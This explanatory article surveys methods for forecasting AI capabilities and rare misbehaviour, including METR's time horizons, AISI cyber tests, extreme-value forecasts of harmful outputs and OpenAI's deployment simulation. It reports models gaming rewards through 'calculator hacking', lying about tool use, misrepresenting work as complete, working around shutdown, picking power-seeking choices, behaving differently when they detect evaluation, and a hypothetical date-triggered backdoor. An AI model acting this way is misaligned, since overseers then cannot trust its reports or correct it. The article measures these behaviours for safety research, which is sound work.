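Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' scores correlated with computing power. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. The share fell to 40% when they measured that probability relative to the other listed options, and fell further when they marked answers as right or wrong. Partial credit, which can smooth out some apparent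 jumps in ability, did not restore the correlation. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, because the shifts in probability between wrong answers don't cancel out.

This explanation doesn't apply directly to SWE-Bench Verified, because the models had at most 13 billion parameters and an agent repairing software doesn't choose from a list of answers. But Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen that found a similar pattern more generally. Computing power predicted combined performance across many tasks but not performance on individual ones, so a regulator would find it harder to forecast one dangerous ability than overall performance.

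### Forecasts from a written description

Trends can't predict scores on a new benchmark that has no past scores. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested whether a language model could predict scores from a description of the test alone. They collected 2,290 results that research papers had reported for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and prepared descriptions of the tests without names or scores. GPT-5 read each description and predicted the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

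GPT-5's predictions of 2025 results were off by 14.8 points on average. Always guessing the average score would have been off by 23.0 points, and a real forecaster wouldn't know that average beforehand. In a small comparison, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions and were off by 19.6 points, while GPT-5 had a lower error on the same tests. Park and colleagues collected another 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. With web search, GPT-5 was off by 14.1 points on these, which makes it unlikely that GPT-5 had just remembered the older results.

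GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two versions of a test would be harder than at predicting exact scores. In about a third of its largest errors on accuracy scores, it underestimated how mistakes accumulate over several steps. That would be a serious weakness in forecasting the abilities of agents, whose tasks often take many steps.

All the predictions were about two existing models. The method could help a researcher estimate how hard a planned test will be for a known model, but the study doesn't show that it can predict how well the next model will do.

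### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take human experts. Its researchers estimate how long an expert needs for each task in a large collection, mostly software work, and record which tasks the model completes. They then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours, though it may work much faster than the expert.

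Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecast depends mainly on the doubling time. If the horizon is H today and doubles every d days, after t days it will be

H × 2^(t/d).

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks and recalculated the trend. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series, which begins in 2019. For models since 2023, it doubled every 165 days with the old tasks and every 131 days with the new ones. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. A year later, the horizon would be about 18 hours at the slowest of these rates, 23 at the middle one and 35 at the fastest.

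The models did not change between the last two estimates. With the new tasks, METR's figures for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This made the trend line steeper, but the new doubling time was still within the uncertainty METR had reported for the old one.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, published a forecast that same month. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she forecast 24 hours because growth might have sped up. She gave an 80% chance that the time horizon would be less than about 40 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

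She did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. By August METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the test could no longer be used to tell whether Cotra's 24 hours was too low. The speed of the rise suggests that it was.

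Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally difficult, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the trend from the 2-to-30-minute range will overestimate progress on longer tasks.

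In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on coding and maths because a computer can check the answers, which is a good reason to expect slower progress on work it can't check.

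### Cyberattacks in simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks a similar trend for hacking. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 newer models were ahead of that trend. AISI also calculated that the length of METR's tasks that models could complete with 80% success was doubling every 4.2 months.

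In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a small, weakly defended network. It then built harder tests, including Zero Energy, which simulated the network of a company with sensitive research. This network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The speed of progress surprised the institute. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI had spent five months preparing the test and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours.

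A test that one model always fails and the next always passes is of little use for calculating a doubling time, because it shows that ability rose past a certain level but not how far past. AISI called its findings a conservative estimate, "a floor, not a ceiling", and said the models' novel behaviour led it to believe they could do more than it had reported.

The test conditions also limit what the result predicts about behaviour. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and the simulated network had no human defenders. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The results are evidence of what the models can do when someone removes the safeguards and orders an attack. Predicting how often the released models would attack a network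 without being asked requires other evidence.

### Research inside the AI companies

Benchmarks give an incomplete picture of work inside companies, and the evidence from that work is mixed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Real tasks were messier than benchmark tasks, and AI systems could handle only much shorter ones than the forecasts implied. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark them. His comparison is a strong argument against treating METR's hours as hours of ordinary office work, but it includes little data from Anthropic, which had not released similar detail.

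METR investigated Anthropic directly for 11 weeks and found that a combined benchmark score for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast that year, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

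These findings are hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Staff using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but METR collected those figures through informal polls and interviews. These individual gains also translated only weakly into overall progress, as the rate of improvement only roughly doubled.

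Naam and METR may both be right. An agent can fail at most long tasks in an ordinary workplace and still speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks under supervision. A forecaster who predicted only the time horizon, with no theory of how people would use the systems, would have learned little about either outcome.

### The predictions of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate its own development and made many specific predictions. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of August 2025. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, the forum user tdko compared this prediction with the results. The best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared, so just over half of the predicted gain had happened.

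The scenario's curve for METR's 80% time horizon was even further off. It reached four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes in August. To match the curve, the horizon would have had to grow almost tenfold in under five months. tdko considered this strong evidence against the assumption that each doubling would take less time than the last. When the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025, it estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

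Later results were more favourable to the scenario. Mowshowitz judges that the twofold acceleration at Anthropic came several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. But Naam, measuring by the length of real tasks, finds that the scenario overestimated progress and that the gap was widening. Whether *AI 2027* was too fast or too slow therefore depends on the measure, which a single overall grade would hide.

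The scenario also predicted how AI systems would behave. In late 2025, its fictional leading model often told researchers what they wanted to hear. In a few contrived demonstrations, it hid evidence that it had failed a task in order to get a better rating. Real models have done both, but sycophancy was already a familiar fault in April 2025, so a forecaster who expected the next model to behave like the last would have predicted it too. The scenario gave no rate for either behavior, so it is hard to say how accurate the predictions were. Both came from reasoning about what training rewards, and a benchmark score of 85% in August would not have made either one more likely to come true.

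## Rare behaviour forecast from a small number of tests

*AI 2027* gave no rates for the misbehaviour it predicted. A company about to release a model needs such rates, even for behaviour too rare to appear in its tests.

Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million queries. The chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 test queries is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. In a billion queries it should happen about 1,000 times.

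Finding no cases in testing also rules out less than people might expect. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 tests would show no cases about 5% of the time. A tester who sees none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 300,000 cases in a billion uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests with no cases.

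Measuring a failure rate precisely takes even more tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares accuracies of 99.9% and 99.999%, which correspond to 1,000 and 10 failures per million queries. A developer testing at random would need about 100 million queries to measure a failure rate of one in 10,000 with a standard error of 1% of that rate.

### From elicitation probabilities to a forecast

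A test that takes one answer per query records only whether the model misbehaved in that answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a single sampled answer shows a given behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful request 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise complies, the request has a p of 0.0001 for compliance. A single answer would almost certainly be a refusal, as it would for a request with a p of one in a billion, but the model is 100,000 times more likely to comply with the first request.

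The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used the riskiest test queries to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger deployment:

1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the n queries expected in deployment, and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the share S of all queries that would score higher. With 1,000 test queries, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
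4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where a is its slope and b its intercept.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score there is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and converting it back to a probability gives the forecast, Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n should exceed.

For example, suppose that in 1,000 test queries the highest p is 0.0001 and the tenth highest is 0.00000001. To keep the arithmetic short, we can draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to all ten. Their scores are −2.22 and −2.91, so a is −3.32 and b is −14.28. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so ψ(n) is −0.83 and Q(n) is 0.1. Here, each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent of the forecast when it is written as a power of ten.

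| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that one query in this many exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−8 | test |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 | test |
| 10,000 | 10^−2, or 1% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1, or 10% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−0.5, or 32% | forecast |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 test queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer. But it should expect 100,000 queries to include one that produces a harmful answer about 10% of the time.

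The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate floods worse than any on record. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel distribution, for which log S falls in a straight line at high scores. They justified this choice by analogy to pretraining, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is a little like training for longer. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts were.

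### How accurate the forecasts were

The team's main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each one, a version of Claude trained to comply with every request wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per topic, which they could calculate without sampling answers.

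They also forecast the share of queries with a p above some threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment. That chance can be high even when every query looks safe. If 100,000 queries each have a p of 0.00003, that chance is about 95%.

In another set of tests, the researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They forecast how likely the model would be, under the worst of these prompts, to choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself elsewhere.

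The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, so ordinary queries influenced its forecasts much more. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
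| Chance of any harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Riskiest system prompt, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above 50%, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The line did better on every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives the more favourable figure that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk when the team extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. Across all the settings for dangerous information, the share was 72%. Given the average error, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was less than two percentage points.

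For misaligned choices, the line's average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Both errors were larger, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, in the cases where a forecast matters most, when no test prompt has yet made the model likely to choose badly. When the team averaged the model's choices over sets of ten questions, neither method was clearly better. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match behaviour in open-ended use. A model that picks "accept the shutdown" from a list could still work around a shutdown while solving maths problems, as some models did in Palisade's tests.

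In a smaller but more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 answers per query on topics where harmful answers were especially rare. They then measured what share contained a keyword from the harmful information. The method's forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for the naive baseline of assuming that the riskiest future query will be no worse than the riskiest test query. When p passed 50% only in the larger set, the method predicted this 75% of the time, a figure that doesn't account for false alarms. The naive baseline would have missed every one of these cases.

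Jones and colleagues also applied the method to automated red-teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another. For a fixed budget, a developer can buy many attacks from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

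### Kinds of query that the test set lacks

Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to estimate how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and measurements taken above it would not reveal the drop. The method could fail in a similar way.

Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works far better than anything else. A set of 1,000 test queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary queries and the forecast is too low. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out how much this matters by splitting the forecast error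 into parts.

One part is chance, which tends to push forecasts up because the method treats the highest test scores as slightly less rare than they usually are. Even the exact value of Q(n) would be lower than the score of the riskiest of n queries about 63% of the time, because the chance that none of them exceeds it is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. In the original results, the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were too low only 34% of the time, which fits this tendency to overestimate risk.

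The rest of the error depends on the model and the queries. If the true tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of query, the forecast tends to be too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the method on real prompts that ChatGPT users had sent and that had been labelled toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

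This is the most serious evidence against relying on the method. The queries in the original misuse tests all came from one model following one set of instructions for each topic, so they probably varied much less than real users' prompts do. Pernice and Aranguri also suggest, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, that the regular pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than how a model's answers vary in a given situation.

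Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split training prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then fine-tuned the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the forecast's squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60. They also applied the approach to an agent navigating a grid with traps, which they believe is the first use of the forecasting method outside language models. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters this way, and they warn that a model trained against a risk score might lower its score without becoming safer.

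### Users who change what they ask

In the original study, Jones and colleagues assumed for every forecast that test and deployment queries came from the same source. They suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta test, but accept that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. They did not study such a distribution shift, but Schwarzer and Niekum did in the password game. When they took test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and deployment prompts from the others, the squared error more than quadrupled.

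Small changes in wording can matter as much as new kinds of attack. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an elicitation probability of about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording.

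A failure may also depend on something absent from every test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton thinks examining a model's internal workings is more promising for such cases than studying its answers.

### The missing error range

The method produces a single number without an uncertainty estimate, which Jones and colleagues list as one of the improvements still to make. If the riskiest of the 1,000 test queries in the worked example had a p of 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, and the tenth highest stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 10% to about 1%. With a p of 0.001, it would rise to about 38%. Using ten points instead of two makes the line steadier, but the highest score in a sample always depends partly on chance.

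Much of the error in the team's forecasts came from chance in which queries were in the test set. When the team averaged forecasts of the share of risky queries over many randomly chosen test sets, the error in orders of magnitude halved. A developer with only one test set can't do this, and wouldn't know whether its forecast was one of the more accurate ones. It could still use a forecast without an error range to rank models or decide where to test further, but such a forecast is a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

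The range would also have to widen as the forecast extrapolates further. The original study extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires six. Jones and colleagues correctly argue that this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic chart, but a tail that bends slightly would have twice the distance over which to depart from the line.

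### Cheaper and more realistic measurements

The method also needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and the fixed harmful sentence estimates them poorly because a model can give the same information in many other words. Sampling answers until a harmful one appears is more accurate but slow. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when they took only its top answer. When they took 10,000 samples per question, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the questions.

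Importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. It draws answers from an unsafe version of the model and corrects for how much more likely that version is to give them. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the real model gives it 0.01% of the time, each appearance counts as one thousandth of a case. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most frontier models.

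Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. This test was much easier than the original study's, because the unseen set was only about twice the size of the set used for the prediction, and a random split would usually put rewordings of the same question in both sets.

Pernice and Aranguri also start from an unsafe version of the model, but blend it with the original in varying proportions. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request and extend the trend to the unblended original. On Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and outperformed importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) had earlier found that importance sampling outperformed a different kind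 of extrapolation on very small models, so the better choice seems to depend on the details.

### Searching for the worst query

Developers more often look for rare failures by rewriting prompts until one makes the model misbehave. This kind of search can find a prompt that causes misbehaviour nine times in ten, but it doesn't show how often anyone will send that prompt. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and may miss others because it tries the wrong prompts. Search results are still more relevant than a forecast when the concern is a determined attacker, who can also search for prompts instead of choosing them at random.

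*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. Its method generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, and produces variations that are at least as severe. If it keeps the worst tenth each time, the prompts left after three rounds represent about one in 1,000 of the original distribution. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers could estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote excessively long replies. But they built the prompts from random points in another model's vocabulary, and state that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Williams and colleagues' replayed conversations are closer to real use but, as Eshra and colleagues note, give less precise estimates when a behaviour is rare enough.

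Nobody appears to have checked any of these forecasts against a real deployment. The "deployments" in the original study were large sets of machine-written queries. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic prompts from real users, but these came from a stored collection that they ran through other models. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use and updating the forecast as queries arrive. A developer could test the forecasts by using the first day's queries to predict the highest elicitation probability over a month, then comparing that prediction with the highest probability measured on the queries users sent.

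## Misbehaviour rates forecast from past user conversations

When a fault is common enough to appear in a large sample of conversations, a developer can compare its forecast with what users later see. OpenAI has done this using conversations replayed by Williams and colleagues, who call their method deployment simulation. The results, published in June 2026, are directly relevant to predicting how often a new chat model will claim to have looked something up when it did not.

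### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. Run an automated audit that searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet.
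4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that show a fault is the forecast of how often it will occur.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how users would respond to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the estimates.

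Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They made three forecasts across these four releases, each by running a model on its predecessor's conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's delusions, and nine concern misconduct, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

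Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it missed half of the lies in each set, the forecast would still match the measured rate, but both would be half the true rate. A close match therefore shows that the simulation predicts what the grader will find, and the accuracy of those findings depends on the grader.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before the team had seen the results. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April and looked at the results the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the team could have chosen its methods knowing how those models had behaved.

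After seeing the GPT-5.4 results, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better than it was, and the team reports the corrected figures.

### What the simulation got right

The simulation's clearest success was in predicting false claims about tools, such as invented search results. GPT-5.2 made these claims in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would make them about three times as often.

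| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
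| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine kinds of forbidden content. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* presents the 92% as if it covered all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but the figure for all 20 was 84%.

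Three of the difficult prompts' six failures were ties. None of the models produced extremist content in those tests, so the tests didn't predict whether the rate would rise or fall, and the researchers counted this as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation still did better, and it could detect changes in a type of misbehaviour that the tests never triggered, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 92% and 54%. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. Only four of the 13 large changes come from the outcome-blinded forecast for GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right.

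The forecast rates were also close to the observed rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that gets the order roughly right will have a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts gives 0.87, also with a median error of about 1.5.

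### Whether it beat the assumption of no change

Before seeing the results, the team predicted that the simulation would beat this naive baseline. The score it chose penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to what happened. If the forecast rate of a fault is p, each reply with the fault adds −ln p to the penalty and each reply without it adds −ln(1 − p). A single case of calculator hacking therefore adds about 11.0 if the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, compared with about 9.1 if it was 11 per 100,000.

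The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average penalty was slightly higher than the baseline's. If neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time (p = 0.66). These results therefore did not support the team's main prediction.

A few common types of misbehaviour largely determined this result, because every case adds to the penalty. The simulation gained a great deal by predicting the rise in lies about tools, but lost slightly more by predicting that invented facts would become half as common, when in fact they became more common. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit, and without it the two methods would have scored almost the same.

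Williams and colleagues emphasise the faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation came closer than the baseline in 8 of 11 cases. Where rates changed less, it came closer in 3 of 9. They are right that a company most needs to know about the large changes. But this division favours the simulation, because the baseline forecasts no change and so must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every case in the first group. A company also can't tell before release which rates will change, except by relying on the simulation's own forecasts, such as that lies about tools will triple and calculator hacking will almost disappear.

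The simulation compared more favourably with difficult prompts, giving the better estimate for 6 of 9 kinds of forbidden content (p = 0.047). Before the corrections, the figures were 8 of 9 and p = 0.006. Williams and colleagues say the corrected result shouldn't count as confirming their prediction, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web-browsing tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. An OpenAI post from December 2025, quoted by the forum user Jayjader, attributes it to a bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools during training. The post says that calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in deployment. It is a simple case of reward hacking, and someone who knew about the bug might have deduced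 that it would occur.

Calculator hacking also tests the audit in step 3, because nobody had listed it as a fault before GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, even though the conversations came from GPT-5. This is encouraging because, unlike the survey on emergent misalignment, the audit did not need anyone to think of the right question first. But they already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit, and the fault was fairly common.

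For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. Its audit of real conversations found none. The threshold depends on the audit catching every new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations, and one retrospective success is weak evidence that it does.

The simulation was much worse at predicting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation forecast a decrease when the rate roughly tripled.

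To find the source of such errors, the team ran a second simulation after the release, putting GPT-5.4 into its own users' conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

observed rate / forecast = (observed rate / second simulation) × (second simulation / forecast).

In the first ratio, the model and the kind of conversation are the same, so any difference comes from the simulated environment, such as a search tool that works differently. In the second, the model and the environment are the same, so any difference comes from changes in users' conversations. The two errors can partly cancel out. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any fault would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking.

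Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the real service, and say they have since fixed it. This kind of fault is easier to correct than a mistaken assumption about users. Changes in users' conversations caused only a small error, but that result comes from successive versions of one chat service, released a few months apart. It is weak evidence about the error to expect with a model that has new abilities or a new kind of user.

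Conversations and instructions change even within one release. For the typical fault, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this weekly variation. The team sampled conversations from a long period of past use and now thinks the most recent ones might have worked better.

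### Whether models recognise the simulation

Replaying real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness, which was already common in GPT-5. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that in 48% of samples GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded, and in 14% it showed awareness that its alignment was being tested. Apollo Research therefore couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in the tests than it would elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness has already influenced alignment evaluations.

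Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored.

| Share of GPT-5.2 transcripts | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
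|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says it is a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The separate copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

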